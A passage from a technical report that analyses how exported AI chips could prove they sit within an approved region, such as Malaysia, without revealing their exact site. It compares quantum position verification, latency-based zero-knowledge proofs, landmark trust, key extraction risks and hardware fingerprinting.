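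This is a serious problem for the two devices at 150 and 450 km. The device at 150 km receives the qubit at 9.5 but the basis only at 10.5. If it keeps the qubit until the basis arrives, it can answer A in time, but the other device can't answer B because it has no qubit to measure. If it forwards the qubit, the other device can answer B, but neither device can answer A in time. Buhrman and colleagues prove that cheaters without entanglement succeed in at most about 89% of rounds, so their chance of passing 100 rounds in a row is at most about 1 in 100,000.

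But cheaters who share entangled particles can break the simple version completely. Two entangled particles give linked measurement results however far apart they are, and the cheaters can use up such a pair to teleport a qubit, which means transferring its state with the help of an ordinary message. With enough entanglement, a more elaborate attack breaks every quantum protocol of this kind. The known general attack needs an amount of entanglement that grows exponentially, so designers aim for protocols that are secure against cheaters who have less.

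In the protocol that Girish and colleagues use as their main example, both landmarks also send long random strings, and the basis depends on both strings. The protocol is provably secure if the number of entangled qubits the cheaters share is within a small limit, which grows with the logarithm of the strings' length. Hiding the position halves this limit.

Behera and Goyal (2026), in *Breaking the Bounded Entanglement Barrier for Quantum Position Verification*, increase the entanglement an attack needs by keeping the time of the challenge secret. The landmarks give the prover a qubit in advance, and one of them asks for it back at a random moment. An honest prover only has to act once, but cheaters have to be ready in every time slot and use up entanglement each time. Girish and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover this protocol because the reply is a qubit, not ordinary data.

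Experiments so far cover short distances. Kavuri and colleagues placed two stations 195 m apart and ran 335 tests of two or four minutes each. Their method doesn't require trusting the quantum hardware, but the version they tested is secure only against cheaters with almost no entanglement. *Loss-Tolerant Quantum Position Verification for Metropolitan Area Networks* (Kon, Bigagli and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with commercially available parts over about 60 m, which took 22 minutes to collect 260,000 valid rounds. In this design, the prover sends photons to a landmark through a fiber, which would be awkward for an operator who wants to hide the prover's building.

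Photons get lost in long fibers, so it would help to keep all the quantum equipment in one place. Earlier protocols that do this need an advanced quantum computer. *Classical Verifier Position Verification from Non-Local Games* (Kon, Kaleoglu and Chakraborty, 2026) requires only entangled particles and simple measurements, split between several devices that could all be in one data center. The landmarks send and receive ordinary messages. The protocol certifies positions that the prover has announced, so it would still need something like a position commitment to hide them.

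### Somebody was there

Girish and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect quantum protocol guarantees only that at least one member of a group of cheaters was at the proven location, not which one. An operator could leave a small quantum device in Malaysia to answer the landmarks while the AI chip works in Shanghai.

Girish and colleagues suggest giving the prover a quantum signing token that nobody can copy, and requiring the prover to sign every reply with it. The protocol would then show where the token is. They doubt this will be easy to define, because an error-correcting code could, for example, spread a token over several places.

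For AI chips, the attestation key already serves this purpose, as long as nobody can copy it. Suppose the chip must answer a challenge by signing all of the challenge's parts. The devices at 150 and 450 km can still exchange the parts, but only the one that holds the key can sign, so one landmark gets its reply too late.

This is the case where a purely classical version works. Girish and colleagues note that timing alone is enough to locate a single prover with no colluding partners, and that their construction turns this method into a zero-knowledge proof without quantum equipment. The drawback is that security then depends on trusted hardware and on keys that never leak, as Kavuri and colleagues say of authentication in general.

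The classical version is the better choice for export controls. If the key is safe, the quantum version adds nothing essential. If someone has copied the key, a device in Malaysia with the copy can pass the quantum test too. Quantum messages would mainly locate that device more precisely, which a regulator that only wants to know the country doesn't need.

### Landmarks that cheat

The theorem assumes that the landmarks follow the rules. Girish and colleagues consider this reasonable for a phone company, which may be curious about its customers but would not want to disrupt their service. An intelligence agency looking for a particular data center would be less reluctant to break the rules.

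Landmarks that break the rules can find the chip with what the paper calls a "poke-around-in-the-dark" attack. In the example, A and B could aim valid challenges at 300 and 450 km but not at 150 km. A chip at 150 km would then have no challenge to answer and couldn't complete the final proof, and the landmarks would learn where it is from its failure. The chip only sees the messages that reach it, so it can't check whether the landmarks treated the other points differently. By leaving out half of the remaining points each time, the landmarks could find one cell among 64,000 in 16 sessions, if the operator kept trying.

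The attack works against any protocol in which the landmarks have to aim a separate message at each point. Girish and colleagues therefore suggest that landmarks only broadcast, or that the prover ignore any message that isn't a broadcast. They conjecture that a protocol with this property could be made secure against dishonest landmarks, but have not proved it.

Extra landmarks could also help. Locating something in three dimensions takes four landmarks, and a phone in a city is often in range of dozens of cell towers. If the prover secretly chose which landmarks to use, someone controlling a few dishonest ones could no longer be sure that their behavior had caused a failure. Landmarks could also check that their neighbors broadcast on time.

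### Perfect clocks and instant answers

In the paper's model, all clocks agree exactly, every signal travels at the speed of light, and computing takes no time. Girish and colleagues call this highly idealized and leave more realistic models to future work.

Any allowance for computing time lets a cheater who computes faster be farther away, as with ordinary distance caps. Behera and Goyal call this a precision error. In the experiment in *Relativistic Position Verification with Coherent States* (2026), the largest excess delay in any round determines the uncertainty of the position.

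Computation is a particular problem for the basic construction because the chip has to handle every candidate point at once. Girish and colleagues sketch a lighter version for protocols in which each landmark sends ordinary data that is independent of what the other landmarks send. Every landmark broadcasts a new random value at each time step. Wherever the chip is, some combination of these values reaches it at the same moment, and it answers that combination. It also sends each landmark one encrypted message per time step, nearly always a dummy. The work per step no longer depends on the number of candidate points.

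### Adapting the method to internet delays

The following assessment is original to this report. It assumes ordinary internet connections, no quantum equipment, and an attestation key that nobody has copied.

The number of candidate points would be manageable. On a square grid, no chip is farther from the nearest point than about 0.7 times the spacing. For Malaysia's 330,000 km², this gives:

| Spacing | Candidate points | Largest distance from a chip to a point |
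|---|---|---|
| 50 km | 130 | 35 km |
| 10 km | 3,300 | 7 km |
| 1 km | 330,000 | 0.7 km |

Internet timings are too imprecise to justify a fine grid. Alpay and Alpay could place the V100 server only within 270 km of its declared site, and Sheng and colleagues got the uncertainty below 100 km for about 45% of the nodes they tested. A grid spacing of 50 km would therefore be enough, and with four landmarks the chip would send about 520 encrypted replies per session.

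Delays are a bigger difficulty. The schedule allows 1 millisecond for a reply from 300 km away, but in fiber the reply takes at least 1.5 milliseconds, and usually more, so an honest chip would miss its deadlines. If the landmarks extended the deadlines by several milliseconds, a real answer could be accepted as coming from a candidate point hundreds of kilometers from the chip. Exact points make little sense under these conditions. It would be better to hide the round-trip time itself and use the region certificate described earlier.

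The lighter version can be adapted to do this. Suppose a landmark in Kuala Lumpur sends a new nonce every 0.1 milliseconds for one second, and the operator's server sends back an encrypted message every 0.1 milliseconds. One of the 10,000 messages contains the chip's signature on one of the nonces, and the rest are dummies of the same length. If the message that arrives at 503 milliseconds contains the nonce sent at 500 milliseconds, the round trip took 3 milliseconds and the chip is within 450 km. The landmark records both times, but its records don't show which message is real or which nonce it contains. At 200 bytes per message, the session would use about 2 MB in each direction.

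Afterward, the landmark signs the root of a Merkle tree that covers all the nonces, messages and times. The circuit looks up one nonce and one message, decrypts the message with the committed key, checks the chip's signature and computes the distance cap. The circuit has to check the signature because the landmark can't read it, although a check by the landmark would take less computation. The chip only has to sign one nonce per session.

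The start time of the message stream must not reveal the delay, a problem Mitrokotsa and colleagues identified. Girish and colleagues' prover calculates its sending times so that all messages arrive on schedule. On the internet, where delays vary, the server could instead start each stream at a random time within a ten-second window, chosen separately for each landmark. The landmark then can't tell a late start from a long trip. It could narrow down the delay by comparing thousands of sessions, but at a few checks a week that would take decades.

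Network addresses would reveal more than the timing would. A landmark needs an address to send its nonces to, and in current proposals, such as Avellar and Grunewald's, it pings each chip individually. The address may identify the data center. Operators could route all traffic through a shared relay in Kuala Lumpur, so that the landmark receives only the relay's address. A relay can't make a distant chip look closer, so the regulator doesn't have to trust it. The detour would lengthen the round trip, but ruling out China from Kuala Lumpur allows about 12 milliseconds for it. The relay's owner and the data center's internet provider would still see where the traffic comes from.

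A dishonest landmark could also adapt the attack with missing challenges by holding back every nonce for 2 milliseconds while recording the original sending times. If the operator can then no longer complete the proof, the chip had less than 2 milliseconds to spare, and the landmark could work out the round-trip time by trying different delays. The operator could abandon the session whenever nonces arrive later than usual, whether or not the chip could still have passed.

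Using encrypted streams is much more complicated than padding every reply to a standard round-trip time. Padding is the better choice if one landmark is enough and a delay of milliseconds is acceptable. Encrypted streams would be worth the effort mainly where the chip needs several landmarks and can't meet one standard set of times for all of them.

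## What the verifier still has to trust

Encrypted streams would hide the timings from the landmarks, but the regulator would still have to trust the landmarks' clocks and the chip's key. All the designs require trust in some device or organization. The table compares the designs.

| Design | Who measures | Who signs | Who sees the position or timings | What the verifier learns | Reported cost | Built? |
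|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H3 cell (Ernstberger and colleagues) | Not specified | Nobody | Prover | The cell | 0.32 s per proof | Circuit only |
| Address on an ID card (Babel and Sedlmeir) | ID issuer | ID issuer | Card holder, issuer | The address is in Bavaria | 16,650 constraints for the polygon | Demonstration |
| Car trips (Bogdanov and colleagues) | GPS tracker | GPS tracker | Car owner | The trips meet the rule; their hash | 2.4 minutes for a year, on a laptop | Prototype with test drive |
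| V-PEA (Krishnan and colleagues) | GPS receiver or mobile modem | Server's TPM, over the proof's hash | Operator, phone company | A particular server is in the region | None | Software prototype |
| flexHEG (Petrie and colleagues) | Processor in the chip's enclosure | The same processor | The device | The device is in an allowed area | None for the location check | No |
| Timed messages without a proof (Avellar and Grunewald) | Landmark | Chip | Landmark, regulator | Distance caps | Under $1 million for firmware, $2.5 to $12.5 million a year for landmarks | Rudimentary H100 prototype |
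| Proof over latency records | Landmarks | Chip and landmarks | Operator, landmarks | The chip is in the region | 0.2 to 1 s with Longfellow (estimate) | No |
| Position commitment (*Private Proofs of When and Where*) | Landmarks | Nobody (the device encrypts its replies) | The device | A device was in the region | None | No |

The GPS designs also depend on the receiver, which a false signal can mislead, and a later signature from the tracker or TPM doesn't correct the error. A proof over latency records avoids this problem, but it requires that nobody has copied the chip's key and that the landmarks report honestly.

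### The chip's key and clock

A valid signature shows only that someone used the chip's key, so the verifier has to trust that nobody has copied the key out of the chip. Tee and Happel point out that Nvidia did not design its confidential computing system to resist advanced attacks by people with physical access. Such an attacker could extract the key with a focused ion beam or a laser scanning microscope. The operator could then put the key in a cheap server in Malaysia, run the chip in Shanghai and still get a valid region proof.

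Each chip has its own key, so the operator would have to repeat the laboratory work for every smuggled chip. A software flaw that disclosed keys would be much worse, because the operator could use it on thousands of chips. The flexHEG enclosure doesn't exist yet, but it should make extraction harder by erasing the key when someone tampers with the enclosure.

A regulator can look for decoys by asking for the chip itself. Avellar and Grunewald suggest picking chips at random by serial number and giving the operator 24 to 48 hours to deliver them to a nearby US embassy or consulate. The operator wouldn't have to say which building the chips came from. But a flight from Shanghai to Kuala Lumpur takes about five hours, so an operator could bring a smuggled chip back in time. They therefore suggest requiring an established carrier such as FedEx, to make shipping from an unauthorized place harder.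 The carrier would then probably know the pickup address.

Embassy staff would also have to switch the chip on and check its signature, because labels are easy to copy. In a 2026 indictment that Avellar and Grunewald describe, US prosecutors accuse three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme used non-working replica servers with serial-number stickers to deceive inspectors.

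The verifier has to trust the chip's clock only if the device times its own messages, as in flexHEG. A landmark could help test the clock by signing the time twice, a minute apart, and the device could compare that interval with its own timer. But an operator who slowed the clock only during the few milliseconds of the timed exchange would pass the test.

### Recognizing a chip without its key

Tee and Happel want to replace the key with a hardware fingerprint. Their program runs one thread on each of a GPU's many small processors, and the threads race to increase a shared counter. The order in which they reach it depends partly on tiny manufacturing differences. The landmark sends a number, called a seed, that selects the threads and adds random delays, so the operator can't reuse an old answer. Before selling the chip, the manufacturer records the chip's answers to many seeds.

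One experiment covered 24 rented Nvidia H200 GPUs, with two seeds per GPU and ten runs per seed, for 480 runs in total. For each GPU and seed, eight runs served as the manufacturer's records, and the other two were used to try to identify the GPU. The closest match was the right GPU in 98.8% of cases (95% confidence interval 97.3% to 99.5%). Using the better match of two runs raised this to 100% (98.5% to 100%).

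These results are promising but don't show that the method would work for export controls. A regulator already knows which chip an operator claims to have, so it needs to know how often a different chip would pass as that one. The paper doesn't report this rate, and an operator with 5,000 chips could search for two that are similar. Tee and Happel also say further work must establish whether fingerprints survive transport, restarts and temperature changes, and whether an attacker could simulate a chip.

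Recording the answers would also take the manufacturer about five hours per chip. Three checks a week for five years need 780 seeds, and each seed needs eight runs of 2.9 seconds.

Fingerprints are also hard to check inside a zero-knowledge proof. The operator makes the proof and so must know its private inputs. But the manufacturer's fingerprint records have to stay secret from the operator, who could otherwise send back a recorded answer without the chip. A landmark would therefore have to compare the fingerprints itself and write the chip's identity into the latency record.

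Alpay and Alpay use a different fingerprint, based on how long each processor takes to read from different parts of the memory. It stayed almost unchanged during six hours of heavy use and distinguished two GPUs with 100% accuracy, but these were different products, an RTX 5090 and an RTX PRO 6000, with different numbers of processors. Alpay and Alpay acknowledge that this doesn't show the fingerprint can distinguish two chips of the same model. Their landmarks also timed the host server instead of the GPU, so the fingerprint and the timings could come from different machines. Relaying messages through a machine in the approved region defeats any scheme in which the timed reply doesn't identify the chip.

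### The landmarks

The region certificate assumes that the landmarks' positions and times are correct. If someone moved a landmark from Kuala Lumpur to Shanghai without updating the list, a chip in Shanghai could get a valid proof. The regulator can inspect a landmark at any time, because its location doesn't need to be secret. Landmarks can also measure round-trip times to each other, and the regulator could remove any landmark whose round trips to its listed neighbors are too long, as they would be from Shanghai.

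A dishonest landmark is harder to detect because it can stay in the right place and report false times. Avellar and Grunewald warn that an adversary who controls a landmark can falsify the timings without tampering with the network. Requiring several certificates that share no landmarks helps only if the same adversary can't control all the landmarks. If one company runs every landmark with the same software, a single break-in could compromise them all. Avellar and Grunewald would have chip manufacturers set up the landmarks, so Nvidia would be checking its own customers. It would be safer to divide the landmarks among several organizations, ideally including some that don't sell chips.

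An operator that colludes with a landmark can produce false proofs, and a landmark that colludes with the regulator threatens the operator's privacy. The landmarks could delete each record after sending it to the operator, but the operator would have to trust them to do so.

Avellar and Grunewald also recommend a central registry that records a specific location for every chip. This would help against false timings, but the regulator would know each chip's address, so a zero-knowledge proof would hide nothing from it. If the registry recorded only each chip's country, the proof could still hide the address.

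### The lists of regions and landmarks

A mistake in the definition of the approved region can make the regulator accept chips that are abroad, even if every measurement and proof is correct. The regulator therefore has to trust whoever maintains the map and the landmark list.

The operator also has to trust these lists, because a regulator could use them to search for a chip. The regulator could ask one operator to prove that a chip is in the western half of Malaysia, then halve the region again after each answer. Starting from 330,000 km², five answers would leave an area about 100 km across. The search works much like the attack in which landmarks send challenges to only some places. It ends when the region is too small to contain the feasible area, because honest proofs then fail too.

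An operator can keep the regulator from using proofs to narrow down a chip's location by answering only for regions that the regulator publishes for everyone and rarely changes. The landmark list needs the same restriction, because a valid proof could also hint at the chip's location if the list had a single landmark near a suspected site. A public log of both lists would let operators check that they all received the same ones.

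### The proof system's setup

Groth16 and similar proofs use elliptic-curve operations called pairings and depend on a secret from their setup. As Wu and colleagues explain, the prover turns the constraints into an equation between polynomials, which holds at every point if the private inputs are valid. The verifier tests the equation at only one random point *s*. The setup publishes *s* in encrypted form, so the prover can calculate with it without knowing it.

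Suppose a false statement leaves a difference of

*x*² − 9*x* + 20

between the two sides of the equation. This is zero only at 4 and 5, so a random *s* from a field with about 10⁷⁶ elements would almost certainly expose the error. But a prover who knows that *s* is 5 can choose the polynomials so that the difference is zero there, and the false proof passes.

The regulator could run the setup itself and destroy the secret, since a forged proof would harm the regulator. The operator would then have to check that the published data is well formed, because faulty data could make the proofs leak private inputs. A partner government that wants to rely on the same proofs would have to trust that the regulator destroyed the secret. If several parties run the setup together, only one of them needs to destroy its share.

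Hash-based proofs such as Longfellow's avoid these problems, which is a considerable advantage if the regulator expects to change the circuit often.

### Proofs that have to last

A large quantum computer could forge Groth16 proofs, but a forgery made in 2040 couldn't replace a proof that the regulator checked and dated in 2026. The address also stays hidden, because a correctly made Groth16 proof conceals its private inputs even from someone with unlimited computing power. Encrypted streams don't have this protection, since a landmark could store them until someone breaks the cipher.

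For new proofs, hash-based systems are the safer choice. Their main disadvantage is much larger proofs, and hashing also takes up much of the proving time. In *Correctable Enrollment and One-Transaction Seed Proofs for Ethereum's Post-Quantum Migration* (2026), Merkle-tree commitments took 49% to 66% of each proof step on three machines without GPU acceleration. Moving the hashing and some related calculations to a GPU made the steps 1.3 to 2.5 times faster. Location proofs are small enough not to need a GPU, but an operator with thousands of AI chips can easily spare one.

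Resisting quantum computers would require changing the chip's signature scheme as well as the proof system. If the chip still signs with ECDSA, a quantum computer could calculate its secret key from the public key without anyone opening the chip. Landmarks can switch to new keys quickly, but chips stay in use for years. A firmware update could perhaps create a quantum-resistant key on existing chips and sign it with the old key, but this would have to happen before anyone can forge the old key's signatures.

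### Mistakes in the circuit

Bogdanov and colleagues warn that errors in fixed-point arithmetic or an unchecked value could undermine a proof's soundness or privacy. Missing constraints are especially dangerous because honest proofs still pass, so ordinary tests don't reveal them.

Ootani cites research on detecting such gaps automatically. One approach searches for two different results that the circuit accepts for the same inputs. In the early Zairn prototype, it would find that the circuit accepts both 0 and 1 as the result of the same distance check. It would be less useful for the region certificate, because the prover is supposed to choose the certificate's weights freely.

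These tools also can't check whether the designer chose the right conditions. If the region circuit omitted the check that the weights have a positive sum, it would correctly enforce its remaining constraints and still accept a chip in Beijing. The designers should prove mathematically that the constraints imply the intended statement, and test the circuit with false claims as well as true ones. Publishing the circuit would let operators check that it doesn't disclose more than it should.

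### Why not let the chip sign the answer?

If the regulator has to trust the chip anyway, a zero-knowledge proof may seem unnecessary. The chip could sign the verdict itself, as Petrie and colleagues suggest for flexHEG devices. Calculating the verdict would take far less time than proving it and would need no circuit or setup.

In Bogdanov and colleagues' design for cars, the tracker signs only raw data, so the current rule can be applied outside the device in a proof that anyone can check.

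This reply is convincing for existing chips, which need only sign a nonce while the operator's ordinary server calculates the feasible area. To sign a verdict, the chip would also need protected software to check the landmarks' signatures and do that calculation itself, and any added code could introduce a flaw. The operator can also use a proof to show that old records satisfy a new rule, even after the chip has failed or been sold.

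The possibility that borders will change is a weaker argument for the proof, because the regulator could send the device a new map with each request, and the device could include the map's hash in its signed verdict. Only a new kind of rule would require new software, and FlexHEG devices would get regular updates anyway. Petrie and colleagues give three months as an example of the interval between updates.

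Anyone can check the signature on a verdict, but this shows only that the device signed it. A SNARK over latency records also shows that the device's answer follows from the landmarks' measurements. Cybernetica's interactive proofs don't let third parties check that.

An operator who stole a key that signs verdicts could sign "inside" from Shanghai without any equipment in Malaysia. If the proof used landmark timings instead, an operator with a stolen key would still need a machine in or near Malaysia to answer the landmarks. This is only a modest advantage, because renting a server there costs little.

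For a finished flexHEG device, a signed verdict would probably be the better choice because it could hide the timings even from the landmarks, unlike an ordinary proof over latency records. But Petrie and colleagues consider it implausible that complete trust in these devices could be justified before they are widely used. They expect early versions to need occasional inspections, and therefore a registry of owners and locations. The regulator would then know the address whether the device signed a verdict or the operator made a proof.

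The regulator already trusts the landmarks to report true times. If one company runs all the landmarks, it already sees those times, so it could work out the feasible area and give the regulator only a signed verdict on whether the chip is inside the approved region. A zero-knowledge proof would let the regulator check the company's arithmetic, but wouldn't hide anything more. The proof becomes much more useful when several organizations run the landmarks, because the operator can then combine their measurements without any of them seeing the others'.

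### Checking the records in a sealed room

Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes another way to check private data. It is about verifying what AI chips compute, not where they are, and it assumes an agreement between rival states such as the United States and China. Network taps record the data center's traffic, and the verifier receives only signed hashes. Later, the verifier picks a random sample, and the prover enters the original data into an evaluation system with no outside connection. The system releases only an answer in an agreed format.

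Cankaya tentatively prefers this air-gapped evaluation, with zero-knowledge proofs as an alternative if they mature enough. That preference is understandable for AI workloads, where checking may require repeating large calculations. The same reason hardly applies to location proofs, which involve a few signatures and some geometry and should take about a second or less. An air-gapped room would also work for latency records, but the two sides would have to build and guard it.

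Cankaya treats any chip that a party didn't make domestically as untrusted, even after an inspection, and doesn't rely on hardware keys or fingerprints as the only defense. A US agency might accept an Nvidia key as evidence of location, but a rival government applying this standard would not. Cankaya instead relies on guards, cameras and inspections at the data center. The verifier would then know where the building is, so hiding its location in a proof would be pointless.

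### What the regulator can learn without breaking the proof

The operator can also reveal the site by sending proofs directly from the data center, because the network address may identify the building. It can avoid this by sending them from the company's headquarters, since it can make the proof on any computer. The chip's own traffic with the landmarks still needs to go through a shared relay.

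Repeated checks can reveal more than any one proof. Suppose 2,000 chips fail to answer on the same afternoon that a power cut affects one district of Johor. The regulator can infer that the chips are probably in that district, even though their earlier proofs showed only that they were in Malaysia. Maintenance and network failures could give similar clues. The regulator could allow each operator a few days to answer, so that short outages don't show. But a longer window gives an operator more time to bring a smuggled chip back for the check.
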